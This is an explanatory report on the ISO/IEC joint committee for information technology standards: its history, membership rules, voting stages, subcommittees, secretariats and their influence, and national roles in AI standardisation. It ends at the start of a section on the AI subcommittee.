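# ISO/IEC JTC 1: structure, subcommittees and secretariats

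## What is JTC 1, and how do its parts fit together?

ISO/IEC JTC 1, short for Joint Technical Committee 1, is the committee through which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for information technology. ISO works across almost every field of industry and the IEC works on electrical and electronic technology, so computing concerns both. JTC 1's standards include the database language SQL, the MPEG-4 video format, the numbering system on credit cards and ISO/IEC 27001, which sets out how an organisation should manage information security. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status.

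The members of ISO and IEC are countries, and one national body represents each country in each organisation, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States or DIN for Germany. Companies and individuals cannot join JTC 1 (Hill, 1992, *Standards Update*). A software company that wants to influence JTC 1's work normally goes through its national body, which is responsible for consulting interested parties in its country and agreeing on one position.

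### The merger of 1987

ISO set up a committee for computers, TC 97, in 1960. The IEC had its own committees in the same field. Early standards from the two organizations included the width of fabric printing ribbons and the programming language ALGOL 60 (ANSI, 2012). Roughly, the IEC dealt with equipment and ISO with storage media and programming languages. According to Hill, the committees' detailed work overlapped, which caused much confusion. He gives most of the credit for ending it to Ed Lohse of Burroughs Corporation, an American computer maker, who pressed for a solution in the mid-1980s.

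In 1987 ISO/TC 97 and the IEC's TC 83 merged to form JTC 1, and a second IEC group, SC 47B, joined later. According to the committee's own chronicle, *SD 2 History*, the organisations merged the committees to stop duplicating each other's work and to make their standards work together. The new committee's main task was to write "base standards" on which committees for particular trades, such as banking or transport, could build.

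ISO and IEC merged their committees more easily than their rules. Because their procedures differed, JTC 1 received its own rulebook, which it later cut down to a supplement to the common ISO/IEC Directives. That supplement is now gone, and one set of rules has applied to all committees of both organisations since 5 October 2026, as Rossi (2026) told ISO's members in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. Older descriptions of JTC 1's special procedures are therefore out of date.

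When Hill wrote, JTC 1 was the only committee that ISO and IEC ran together. They now also run JTC 3 for quantum technologies, JTC 4 for smart and sustainable cities, and JTC 5 for digital product passports, which are electronic records that accompany a product. JTC 1 started a working group on quantum computing in June 2020 and closed it in May 2024, when the subject moved to JTC 3.

### Size

JTC 1's formal scope is "Standardization in the field of Information Technology". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (November 2025), 47 national bodies participate in the committee, 58 observe it, and more than 4,500 experts take part. JTC 1 has published over 3,600 standards and is developing more than 500 others. It divides this work among 24 subcommittees, as well as four working groups and three joint working groups directly under JTC 1.

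The chronicle lists 49 participating countries for 2025 instead of 47, perhaps because its editors counted on a different date. Either figure is well up from 34 in 2020. Over the same years the number of observers fell from 66 to 58, so many of the new participants were probably former observers that took on the duties of full membership.

### Who sits at each level

The ISO Technical Management Board and the IEC Standardization Management Board are at the top of the structure. National bodies hold the seats on both boards. The boards establish technical committees, approve their chairs, decide which national body provides each committee's secretariat (its administration), maintain the Directives and deal with appeals, but they do not write standards. Both boards must agree to create a joint committee.

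JTC 1 is the next level down, and its members are also national bodies. Under the current Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026, 21st edition), each national body chooses its status in every committee. A P-member (participating) must vote on the committee's formal questions and drafts, and it contributes to meetings. An O-member (observing) receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. Each country has one vote in a joint committee, and a country with separate bodies for ISO and IEC sends a single delegation. Most questions need a simple majority of the P-members voting, and abstentions do not count.

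P-members must vote or risk losing their status. If one misses a ballot on a new proposal, an enquiry draft or a final draft, the secretariat reports it and the chief executive's office sends a reminder. If the country doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an O-member and must wait 12 months before it can ask to be a P-member again. A country with no opinion can meet its duty to vote by abstaining.

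JTC 1 itself mostly decides which subjects to take up and which groups to set up. It does this at a plenary meeting twice a year and by ballot in between, with help from advisory groups. The subcommittees do most of the technical work. Each has its own subject, chair and secretariat. Their members are also national bodies, which join each subcommittee separately. A country can be a P-member of JTC 1 without joining SC 28, which covers office equipment, or join SC 28 without belonging to JTC 1.

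Working groups are the only part of JTC 1 made up of individuals rather than countries. P-members appoint the experts, who act in a personal capacity, so an engineer whom DIN appoints has no duty to argue the German position. A convenor leads each group, and its members work by consensus, without formal votes on a text, until they have a draft that the subcommittee can circulate. Many experts work for companies with a stake in the outcome, and acting in a personal capacity does not remove their employers' influence. This is the main route by which industry knowledge and preferences enter a text.

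Other organisations take part through liaisons, formal links that carry no vote. JTC 1 and its subcommittees have more than 400 of these, most of them with other committees. For outside organisations there are three categories:

- **Category A** organisations contribute to a whole committee. They may comment on drafts, propose new standards and appoint experts to working groups. JTC 1 has four: the European Commission, the International Telecommunication Union, the International Civil Aviation Organization and Ecma International, an industry association.
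- **Category B** is for intergovernmental bodies that only want to stay informed.
- **Category C** organisations join a single working group. ISO lists two at JTC 1 level, the World Economic Forum and Small Business Standards.

An applicant in any category needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting. Category A comes close to membership for an organisation that does not represent a country. The committee must treat its comments like those of a national body, but the organisation cannot vote.

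### How a proposal becomes a standard

Suppose DIN wants an international standard for the spoken commands that ticket machines should recognise. Its proposal would best fit SC 35, the subcommittee for user interfaces, which already has a series of standards on voice commands. The proposal would pass through five stages before publication.

| Stage | Text | Who decides | What approval takes | Period |
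|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members of SC 35 | Two-thirds of those voting, plus enough countries committing experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in the working group | Consensus, without a ballot | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | Chair of SC 35, after P- and O-members comment | Consensus among P-members | 8 to 16 weeks for comments |
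| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies | Same as at enquiry | 6 weeks |

DIN begins by filling in a form. It has to justify the project, supply a first draft or at least an outline, nominate a project leader and suggest a working group. The P-members of SC 35 then vote, while JTC 1 only receives a copy for information. Approval at this stage requires a two-thirds majority, and at least five of the countries voting yes must also promise experts (four, if the subcommittee has 16 P-members or fewer). This stops countries from approving work that nobody intends to do. A country that votes no has to give its reasons, or its vote doesn't count.

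The working group now writes the text. Since October every project has had to belong to a working group, so SC 35 could not run this one directly. When the experts agree on a draft, it goes to the members of SC 35 for comment. National positions are supposed to come out at this committee stage, which normally passes without a vote. The chair judges whether there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair and the secretariat must try in good faith to resolve any such opposition. If they fail, they may go ahead anyway, though the objectors can appeal. If the chair is in doubt about consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter. The chair can also skip the committee stage once the convenor or project leader has checked that the experts agree.

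At the enquiry stage, every national body can vote, including those that never joined SC 35. A draft must meet both conditions in the table. If 30 P-members vote, 20 in favour and 10 against, the draft has the two-thirds it needs from P-members. If nobody else votes, though, it fails, because a third of all votes are negative and the limit is a quarter. So when only P-members vote, a draft needs three-quarters of their votes. If ten countries outside the subcommittee also vote yes, the negative share falls to a quarter and the draft passes. Outside votes can also defeat a draft that most P-members support. A draft with a vote of 25 to 5 among P-members fails if ten outside countries vote no. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

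A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise, the working group revises it and the national bodies usually vote again, on a final draft whose technical content can no longer change. The central office then has six weeks to publish. A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, and one for an international standard can get a single extension of up to 12 months. The central office cancels projects that run over.

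Existing texts can take a shorter route. Many computing standards start in industry consortia, and one of these, the World Wide Web Consortium, has turned several of its specifications into ISO/IEC standards through a procedure used only by JTC 1. Rossi explains that this procedure has now been replaced by a common "adoption process" for outside documents that fill a recognised gap in a committee's programme.

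### Working groups directly under JTC 1

Four working groups report directly to JTC 1 rather than to a subcommittee. In its list of these groups, JTC 1 dates WG 11 (smart cities) to 2015, WG 12 (3D printing and scanning) to 2017, WG 13 (trustworthiness) to 2019 and WG 15 (the vocabulary of JTC 1) to 2022. Their experts work as they would in any other working group, but JTC 1 appoints the convenor, its 47 participating countries (P-members) vote on new proposals, and its chair decides whether a committee draft has consensus. A text from WG 12 therefore goes to all 47 countries, whereas one from a group under SC 35 goes first to the countries that chose to join SC 35.

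A subject may be handled at this level because it spans the subcommittees, as a shared vocabulary does, or because it is still new. Several earlier groups grew into subcommittees. The group on user interfaces became SC 35 in 1998, the one on governance of IT became SC 40 in 2013, and those on sensor networks and the internet of things together became SC 41 in 2016. A working group is also easier to close than a subcommittee. It ends six months after its last project unless the committee manager can point to upcoming work, while a subcommittee continues until its parent votes to dissolve it.

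A joint working group serves two or more committees that want the same standard. JWG 1, on planning the infrastructure of smart cities, belongs to JTC 1 and to ISO/TC 268/SC 1, an ISO subcommittee for smart community infrastructure. The partners must agree on who administers the group, who may join and whether it has one convenor or two. ISO lists JWG 1 under JTC 1, which suggests that JTC 1 is the administrator. The administrator is responsible for keeping the project in its programme, preparing the drafts, handling the comments and maintaining the standard after publication. Both committees comment on the committee draft, and both must reach consensus before it moves on. Neither can change the scope alone. For the later ballots, one ballot in the administering committee is enough if the same organisation manages both partners. A group that links an ISO committee with an IEC committee needs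 a ballot in each organisation.

JTC 1 reports three joint groups at its level in its business plan but does not name them. ISO's page lists only one, JWG 1, under JTC 1. The page lists a second among the groups that other committees run. ISO/TC 204, the committee for intelligent transport systems, leads this group with JTC 1, and it covers city data for transport planning. The third is most likely a group on a "City Information Model", which ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2023) approved together with the IEC's systems committee for smart cities. It is not on ISO's page, which would make sense if the IEC administers it. All three deal with cities, a subject for which ISO and IEC now also have JTC 4, so JTC 1 may not keep them permanently.

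## Who steers JTC 1, and how are subcommittees created or closed?

JTC 1's members steer it mainly through the plenary, a week-long meeting held every May and November. Only the national delegations vote, which excludes even the chair of JTC 1. Subcommittee chairs and liaison organisations can join the discussion.

### What the plenary decides

The plenary met in São Paulo on 4–8 May 2026. The meeting notes (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) list delegations from 25 of the 47 P-members and one observer country (Peru), as well as people from 19 of the 24 subcommittees. Turnout was a little higher in Singapore a year earlier, with 29 P-members listed (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

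A P-member faces little penalty for skipping plenaries. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a country counts as persistently inactive only if it misses two meetings in a row, both in person and online, and also has no expert in the technical work. But it cannot vote by proxy, so at a meeting the size of São Paulo's, an ordinary resolution needs at most 13 votes, and one that requires two-thirds needs at most 17. Absent countries can vote only when JTC 1 holds a ballot by correspondence.

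JTC 1 can make many decisions alone. It sets up and closes its own working, advisory and ad hoc groups, defines the titles and scopes of its subcommittees, approves their chairs and gives them new topics. At its São Paulo plenary, it assigned resource-efficient software to SC 39, which deals with sustainability and data centres. SC 39 plans a technical report, a document that informs readers but sets no requirements, with help from experts in software engineering (SC 7) and AI (SC 42). The plenary also appointed the next chairs of SC 7 and SC 34 (document formats), and ordered a summer survey of national bodies and JTC 1's own groups about possible future work.

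The management boards must ratify the creation or closure of a subcommittee, and they also approve JTC 1's own title, scope and chair. At its November 2025 plenary in Chengdu, JTC 1 chose Laura Lindsay as its next chair, subject to approval by both boards (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026) date her appointment to 7 January. The Technical Management Board decided by correspondence, which suggests that this kind of approval is usually routine.

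The November meeting also serves as an annual review. Since 2025, every subcommittee and every working group directly under JTC 1 has had to send the meeting a report on who could succeed its current leaders. Subcommittees send their business plans too. In June, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2 (2026), the subcommittee for character sets, agreed to submit its plan to the November 2026 plenary.

### Advisory and ad hoc groups

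Between plenaries, JTC 1 relies on advisory groups to prepare its decisions. These groups can propose that JTC 1 start a standard or a working group, but they can't draft standards, and their results are only recommendations. Their members can be committee officers, liaison representatives or people nominated by national bodies. Unlike the experts in a working group, some of these nominees are allowed to represent their country's interests.

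| Group | Subject | Task |
|---|---|---|
| AG 1 | Communications | Publishes a newsletter and organises public outreach |
| AG 2 ("JETI") | Emerging technology and innovation | Looks for subjects that JTC 1 should take up |
| AG 14 | Systems integration | Advises on subjects that several committees share |
| AG 15 | Standards and regulations | Studies how JTC 1 should involve governments and regulators |
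| AG 19 and AG 20 | Drones and smart communities (probably) | Coordinate with ISO subcommittees in these fields |
| AG 22 | World Economic Forum | Coordinates on shared interests such as digital trust |
| AG 23 | Metaverse | Coordinates work on virtual worlds |

JTC 1 had seven advisory groups in November 2025, before it created AG 23. According to its business plan, two advisory groups guide cooperation with ISO's subcommittees for drones and for smart community infrastructure. These are most likely AG 19 and AG 20, because the subjects of the other five are known.

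JETI probably has the most influence on which subjects JTC 1 takes up. It tracks new technologies through an annual survey and technology trend reports, and according to the business plan, its process led to the creation of SC 42 and SC 43. It also hosts a yearly "foresight workshop". The three-hour workshop in January 2026 drew 125 people. According to a newsletter from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), it identified "physical AI", meaning systems that perceive and act in the physical world, as a subject that needs standards immediately, and found that neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain, could wait.

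Ad hoc groups have a narrower job, which is to study one defined question, report by a target date and then close. JTC 1 set up AhG 11 in Chengdu to review a trend report on neuromorphic computing and make recommendations by May 2026. In May the plenary renewed the group to analyse the same report further and identify areas for new standards. The renewal fits the workshop's view that the technology is still exploratory, but it also shows that a group can reach its target date without settling its question. AhG 8, on succession planning, finished its work, and JTC 1 closed it in May 2025 and introduced the yearly succession reports at the same meeting.

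AhG 12, which JTC 1 created in São Paulo, deals with JTC 1's own organisation. Some committees have a "horizontal function", meaning they write standards that many other committees build on. The IEC has a process for identifying such committees, and AhG 12 is to make the case for a similar process. Lindsay leads both AhG 12 and AG 23.

AG 23 grew out of a two-year trial of "strategic coordination groups", which ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) began in Darwin in May 2024 on the recommendation of AG 21, an advisory group on JTC 1's structure. In these groups, leaders of subcommittees and working groups would coordinate subjects that cut across their committees. One of the two groups dealt with data management and data governance, and the other with the metaverse.

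In November 2025 JTC 1 widened the scope of the metaverse group to include the "CitiVerse" (virtual worlds for cities) and work outside JTC 1. Six months later it turned that group into AG 23 and closed the data group, giving no reason beyond the end of the pilot. According to the second-quarter newsletter of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), AG 23 has a larger mandate than its predecessor, and its tasks are to maintain a roadmap, review new projects and work with outside organisations. JTC 1 therefore still coordinates work on the metaverse, but through an ordinary advisory group, which can do the same job. The current Directives have no separate category for a strategic coordination group.

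### How a subcommittee begins

To create a subcommittee, JTC 1 needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, at least five members that intend to participate actively, and a national body ready to run the secretariat. The boards then ratify the decision. JTC 1 can therefore enter a new field within its broad scope without the 12-week vote among all the national bodies of ISO or the IEC that a new technical committee requires.

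The rules do not prescribe how a subject should mature before that vote, and the routes have varied a lot. SC 40 took the longest of three recent examples. At its 2008 plenary in Nara, JTC 1 created a group on the corporate governance of IT, meaning how an organisation's leaders direct its use of technology. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's history of its working groups, the group became WG 8 in 2012 and SC 40 in 2013, five years after work on the subject began. SC 40 also took on IT service management, so its scope was wider than WG 8's.

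SC 43 covers brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain directly to a machine. The subject first went through an advisory group, and JTC 1 created the subcommittee while the field was still young. SC 43's scope is not settled. It has an ad hoc group on updating the scope, and in Chengdu JTC 1 asked for a progress report by May 2026. SC 43 can only recommend a new scope, which JTC 1 must then decide on.

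SC 44 was created much more quickly. At the Darwin plenary, JTC 1 set up AhG 9 to study the future of consumer protection and privacy in its work. Eight months later, on 13 January 2025, ISO's board ratified a subcommittee on consumer protection and "privacy by design", which means building privacy into a product from the start. ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2025* (2025) do not mention AhG 9, but the subject and the dates make a connection very likely. The process may have been quick because ISO already had a project committee, PC 317, that had written a standard on privacy by design for consumer goods and services, and its chair attended the Darwin plenary. JTC 1 was probably giving existing work a permanent committee.

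Not every working group becomes a subcommittee, and JTC 1 may close those that do within a few years. In 1991, JTC 1 created a group on electronic data interchange, the automatic exchange of business documents such as orders and invoices. The group became SC 30 in 1994, and JTC 1 closed it in 1997.

### How a subcommittee ends

Published standards still need maintenance after a subcommittee closes. The Directives give that duty to the parent committee, but JTC 1 has usually passed the projects to another subcommittee. SC 11 wrote standards for magnetic tapes and floppy disks. When JTC 1 closed SC 11 in 2003, it moved the projects to SC 23, which covers digital storage media and had also inherited the work of the subcommittees for magnetic disks and instrumentation tape. JTC 1 also moved the projects of SC 26, which covered microprocessor systems, to SC 25 in 1999.

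Most closures date from that period. JTC 1 closed four subcommittees, including SC 30, at its 1997 plenary in Ottawa. SC 33 took over some of their work, but JTC 1 closed it too a year later. The latest dated closure in JTC 1's list of past and present subcommittees is SC 11. Since then JTC 1 has created seven subcommittees, SC 38 to SC 44. All of them are still active, partly because two-thirds of the countries voting must agree to close a subcommittee.

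By contrast, WG 14, the working group on quantum computing, ended because its subject moved to JTC 3. Creating JTC 3 was up to the two management boards, so JTC 1 could not have kept quantum technology simply by promoting its working group. JTC 1 now follows the subject from outside, and JTC 3 sent a liaison representative to São Paulo.

### Competition from consortia and open source

JTC 1 also has to compete for work. Much of the competition comes from industry consortia, which are groups of companies and other organisations that write specifications together. In its business plan, JTC 1 estimates that hundreds of consortia compete with it for new proposals. It admits that people sometimes find them easier and faster, and that most give their results away. Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change, similarly argue that they can develop a shared solution quickly,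 adapt it freely and charge nothing for it.

JTC 1 does not really dispute the criticism. On speed, it points out that many proposals now arrive with a preliminary draft and that many working groups meet online. It adds that the publication process, which ISO and IEC run, could still be faster and better. Price is harder for JTC 1 to change, because ISO and IEC own the copyright and sell the standards. ISO/IEC 27001 is one of their best sellers. An ad hoc group, AhG 5, has been looking at making JTC 1's standards freely available and was still active in November 2025. In 2024, JTC 1 also asked its subcommittee chairs to report on their contacts with the open-source community.

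JTC 1 has responded mainly by adopting specifications that consortia write. Under the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) process, which the World Wide Web Consortium used, JTC 1 approved outside organisations as submitters that could then submit finished specifications. It had 18 such submitters in late 2025. The process filled gaps in JTC 1's catalogue and gave the consortia international recognition, which can matter to governments and foreign buyers.

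The common adoption process that has taken over from this procedure also replaces an older "fast track", as Rossi announced. For a consortium, it has four steps:

1. The consortium applies to a committee to become a "recognized submitter". The P-members vote for eight weeks, and two-thirds of those voting must agree. The status lasts two years at first, and the committee can extend it for five years at a time.
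2. The consortium submits a published document with a report that explains it. The first one is due within six months, with one possible extension of another six.
3. The P-members vote for four weeks on whether to start the adoption, again with a two-thirds threshold. The chair then decides whether to go ahead.
4. All national bodies vote on the document for 12 weeks, under the same rules as for an ordinary enquiry draft.

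The ballots take 24 weeks for a consortium's first document and 16 for later ones, compared with the 36-month limit for an ordinary project. Another route skips the first step and lets the committee's secretariat, a P-member or a category A liaison propose an existing document from any source, if the organisation that published it consents.

Even after ISO and IEC adopt a consortium's specification and sell it, the consortium may still offer it for free. ISO and IEC publish the adopted text under their own copyright, but the consortium keeps the copyright in its original and can continue to give it away.

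The faster process gives national bodies less control over the text. They can make technical comments, but if the document needs immediate changes, the adoption ends unless the submitter has agreed to put it through ordinary development instead. Other comments wait for a future revision, which the consortium may write itself and submit through the same process. Companies can usually join a consortium directly and shape a specification there without going through a national body. The countries in JTC 1 can then do little except accept or reject it.

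## Who holds the secretariats, and what power does that give?

ANSI holds the secretariat of JTC 1 and of seven of its 24 subcommittees, more than any other national body. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the national body that holds a secretariat appoints a committee manager to do the daily work. JTC 1's committee manager is Lisa Rajchel of ANSI.

### What a secretariat does

Much of a secretariat's work is routine administration. It sends out drafts, collects comments, starts ballots, updates the membership record and checks whether projects meet their target dates. For meetings, it sets the agenda and distributes the documents. It puts decisions in writing so that delegates can confirm them before they leave, posts them within 48 hours and circulates the minutes within four weeks. It also advises the chair, convenors and project leaders on procedure, and must make sure the committee follows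 the Directives.

Some tasks require more judgement. After countries have commented on a committee draft, the secretariat has four weeks to compile the comments and propose what to do next, in consultation with the chair and the project leader. It can propose discussing the draft at a meeting, circulating a revised version or moving on to the enquiry stage. The secretariat also nominates the committee's chair, and it can propose new standards or suggest cancelling a project that is very late or has little support.

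The secretariat role carries no vote, and the secretariat must act "in a purely international capacity", which means setting aside its own country's position. When a country votes against a new project and gives a reason, the secretariat may not judge whether the reason is valid. It may settle an uncontroversial question without a vote by giving members four weeks to object, but it must hold a vote if any P-member objects.

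### How a country gets a secretariat and can lose it

JTC 1 assigns the secretariats of its subcommittees. If two or more countries want the same one, the management boards decide, as they do for JTC 1's own secretariat. A candidate has to participate actively in the committee and have enough resources for the work. The rules on assignment contain no other criteria, so the boards have a lot of discretion. In March 2026, for example, Iran, Russia and Sweden offered to run an ISO subcommittee on automated mining, and ISO's board chose Sweden without giving a reason in its resolution.

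The national body must provide staff, equipment, travel and any translation. The central offices in Geneva cannot do the work for it, even temporarily. The Directives require "adequate administrative and financial means or backing", which allows an industry association or a company to help with the cost.

A secretariat has no fixed term. A country can give one up with at least 12 months' notice. To take one away, the other countries need to show that the holder persistently fails to do its job. For a subcommittee, JTC 1's P-members can decide this by a simple majority. ANSI, as JTC 1's secretariat, would then ask the subcommittee's other P-members for offers to take over. A complaint about ANSI's own work for JTC 1 would go to the management boards, and the countries in JTC 1 could not remove ANSI by themselves.

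The boards may change some of this. In January 2026 they revived a joint task force to review how the joint committees work and how the boards make decisions about them. The task force is due to report by the end of the year, though its mandate does not mention secretariats specifically.

### Secretariat, chair and national vote

The secretariat, the chair and the national delegation are separate roles, but they are easy to confuse, especially in JTC 1, where the United States currently has all three. ANSI runs the secretariat, and Phil Wennblom, an American, is the chair until the end of 2026. The US delegation has one vote, like any other.

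The chair judges consensus, leads meetings and decides what happens to a draft after the enquiry ballot. Chairs must set aside their national position, so they cannot be delegates in their own committee. They cannot break ties, so a tie leads to more discussion. A first term lasts up to six years. Extensions of up to three years are possible, but nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years in total.

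ANSI nominated Wennblom's successor, Laura Lindsay. ISO lists her as "chair elect" for 2026, which gives her a year to learn the job, and as chair from 2027 to 2029. With extensions, she could stay until the end of 2035. As long as ANSI keeps the secretariat, it nominates a new chair whenever the post becomes vacant.

The US vote is separate from the secretariats. ANSI is the US national body, but the US position on JTC 1's work comes from the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which is based at a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council. INCITS's *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups* lists its Executive Board as the advisory group for JTC 1 itself and specialised INCITS committees as the advisory groups for most of the subcommittees. But the Telecommunications Industry Association covers SC 25, the trade association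 AIM Global covers SC 31, and the National Information Standards Organization covers SC 34.

SC 23, SC 35 and SC 36 have no US advisory group. The United States also does not participate in JTC 1's working groups on smart cities and on 3D printing and scanning, even though ANSI administers JTC 1.

### The secretariats of the 24 subcommittees

ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Centres of expertise* lists ANSI with the most secretariats, followed by Japan's JISC with five, and Korea's KATS and Britain's BSI with three each.

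| Subcommittee | Subject | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| SC 2 | Codes for letters and symbols in digital text | JISC (Japan) |
| SC 6 | Networks and data exchange between systems | KATS (South Korea) |
| SC 7 | Software and systems engineering | BIS (India) |
| SC 17 | Identity documents and smart cards | BSI (United Kingdom) |
| SC 22 | Programming languages | ANSI (United States) |
| SC 23 | Digital storage media | JISC (Japan) |
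| SC 24 | Computer graphics and virtual reality | BSI (United Kingdom) |
| SC 25 | Cabling and connections between IT equipment | DIN (Germany) |
| SC 27 | Information security, cybersecurity and privacy | DIN (Germany) |
| SC 28 | Printers and other office equipment | JISC (Japan) |
| SC 29 | Formats for images, audio and video | JISC (Japan) |
| SC 31 | Barcodes, radio tags and similar identification | ANSI (United States) |
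| SC 32 | Databases and data management | ANSI (United States) |
| SC 34 | Document formats | JISC (Japan) |
| SC 35 | User interfaces | AFNOR (France) |
| SC 36 | Technology for education and training | KATS (South Korea) |
| SC 37 | Biometrics, such as fingerprint recognition | ANSI (United States) |
| SC 38 | Cloud computing | ANSI (United States) |
| SC 39 | Sustainable IT and data centres | ANSI (United States) |
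| SC 40 | IT services and governance of IT | Standards Australia |
| SC 41 | Internet of things and digital twins (virtual models of physical things) | KATS (South Korea) |
| SC 42 | Artificial intelligence | ANSI (United States) |
| SC 43 | Brain-computer interfaces | SAC (China) |
| SC 44 | Consumer privacy by design | BSI (United Kingdom) |

JTC 1's page is out of date in places, such as its titles for SC 27 and SC 41. But other official pages confirm nine of the secretariats. ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology* lists the same seven American ones, ISO names India for SC 7, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) names DIN for SC 25. Some of the other 15 may have moved since JTC 1 last updated its page.

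### Delegated secretariats

The national body in the table often delegates the work. The United States holds more than 100 secretariats in ISO and the joint committees. ANSI delegates most of its ISO secretariats to American organisations that know the industry, and its own staff run others when an industry or another ANSI constituent asks. In JTC 1, ANSI staff manage the parent committee, SC 37 and SC 42. Bill Ash, a director at INCITS, manages SC 22, SC 32, SC 38 and SC 39. Eddy Merrill manages SC 31. His email address suggests he works at GS1, which runs the system of product numbers used in most retail barcodes.

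| Committee | Committee manager | Chair | Who forms the US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 1 | Lisa Rajchel (ANSI) | Phil Wennblom (US) | INCITS Executive Board |
| SC 31 | Eddy Merrill (probably GS1) | Henri Barthel (Belgium) | AIM Global |
| SC 38 | Bill Ash (INCITS) | Anish Karmarkar (US) | INCITS/Cloud Computing |
| SC 42 | Heather Benko (ANSI) | Wael William Diab (US) | INCITS/Artificial Intelligence |

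Other countries have similar arrangements. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists an address for SC 25 at ZVEI, an association of German electrical manufacturers, and one for SC 28 at Fuji Xerox, which made printers and copiers. The Fuji Xerox entry is probably old, since the company has changed its name, but it shows how close a secretariat can be to the industry its standards affect.

A national body that delegates a secretariat stays responsible for it, and the duty of neutrality still applies. That duty is more awkward in the four subcommittees that Ash manages, because INCITS has to administer them impartially while its own committees decide what the United States wants from them. In JTC 1 and SC 42, different organisations do these two jobs.

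### Does a secretariat bring influence?

The right to nominate the chair is probably the most valuable part of holding a secretariat. Two-thirds of the P-members voting in JTC 1 must approve a subcommittee's chair, but members can only accept or reject the secretariat's candidate. JTC 1 lists a country for 19 of the 24 subcommittee chairs, and 13 of those 19 come from the same country as their subcommittee's secretariat.

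The chair judges consensus in consultation with the committee manager. The two also decide, case by case, which interests are important enough for their opposition to count. Under the Directives, opposition is "sustained" only if someone has expressed it at a meeting with minutes, and the secretariat writes the minutes of the committee's meetings.

A secretariat also learns about proposals and ballot results early. A country that wants a new standard has to discuss it with the committee's leadership before submitting the proposal form. The chair and secretariat can then review the proposal, normally for up to two weeks, and add comments and recommendations before the other countries vote. After an enquiry ballot, the chair and secretariat get the results and comments as soon as voting closes, whereas the full report can take up to 12 weeks to reach national bodies.

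Secretariats also provide continuity, because chairs eventually have to leave but secretariats and committee managers do not. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, Heather Benko has been committee manager of SC 42 since ISO and IEC set it up. People who have run a committee for that long know its history and procedures better than most delegates, who may rely on their advice.

These powers are mainly procedural, though, and other countries can check many of them. If the secretariat wants to revise a committee draft or send it to the enquiry stage, two P-members can force a discussion at a meeting by objecting within eight weeks. Working-group experts write the texts, and the committee's members choose the convenor if there are several candidates. A secretariat can speed up a draft, slow it down or affect how members see their options, but it cannot push through a standard that more than a quarter of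 the voting countries oppose.

The neutrality rule is a weaker safeguard. A committee manager could favour one side through small choices, such as where to put an item on the agenda, without clearly breaking a rule. A country can appeal against a particular decision, but removal requires persistent failure, which would be hard to prove.

The six subcommittees where JTC 1 lists a chair and a secretariat from different countries suggest that national bodies do not always try to keep both posts:

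- **SC 24:** British secretariat, Korean chair
- **SC 29:** Japanese secretariat, American chair
- **SC 31:** American secretariat, Belgian chair
- **SC 34:** Japanese secretariat, British chair
- **SC 36:** Korean secretariat, Australian chair
- **SC 41:** Korean secretariat, Canadian chair

SC 34's entry may soon change, because JTC 1 appointed the subcommittee's next chair in May. In all six cases, the secretariat presumably either preferred a foreign candidate or had no suitable one at home. Splitting the posts also means that no country supplies both of the people who run the committee. Since October 2026 the Directives have encouraged secretariats to consider candidates from other countries, which ISO (2026) expects to widen the choice and make representation more balanced. Secretariats do not have to do so, and ANSI had already nominated Lindsay by then.

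China's role in AI standards is better evidence that a country can have influence without holding the secretariat. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (王 and 曹, 2026) reports figures that China's market regulator gave at a press conference on 24 November. China has 155 expert registrations in SC 42 and is represented in all of its working groups. The number of people is probably lower, since one expert can register in several groups. Across all AI work in ISO and IEC, China has nearly 400 registered experts.

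The regulator also said China has led the development of 29 foundational AI standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) adds another 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. These totals need some caution because they come from the Chinese government, they include standards still in development, and many of the 78 probably belong to committees other than SC 42. The regulator gave no comparable figures for the United States.

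To "lead" a standard most likely means that China proposed it and supplied the project leader. This gives a country more direct influence over the content than running the secretariat does, because the proposer normally provides the first draft or an outline, and the project leader manages the work until publication. One project China promotes is a guide to the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes. ANSI's secretariat has not kept China from starting projects, though Chinese proposals still need a two-thirds majority and experts from several countries.

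ANSI has one advantage in SC 42 that China lacks. Wael Diab has chaired the subcommittee since its creation in 2017, and ISO lists his term as ending in 2027. He will have served about ten years by then, so the nine-year limit should rule out another extension. The central office is due to ask ANSI for a nomination twelve months before the term ends, around the end of 2026. ANSI can nominate another American or someone from another country or, if it has no candidate, hold a 12-week open call.

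## Which subcommittees deal with AI, and how do they divide the work?

SC 42, which ANSI administers, leads JTC 1's work on artificial intelligence. JTC 1 voted to create it at a plenary in Vladivostok in 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. At that meeting, SC 42 agreed to include societal concerns in its programme in response to comments from ISO's Technical Management Board, which had reviewed the plan. Ratification of the subcommittee's creation was complete that May. SC 42 also took over the projects of WG 9, JTC 1's working group on big data, which then closed.

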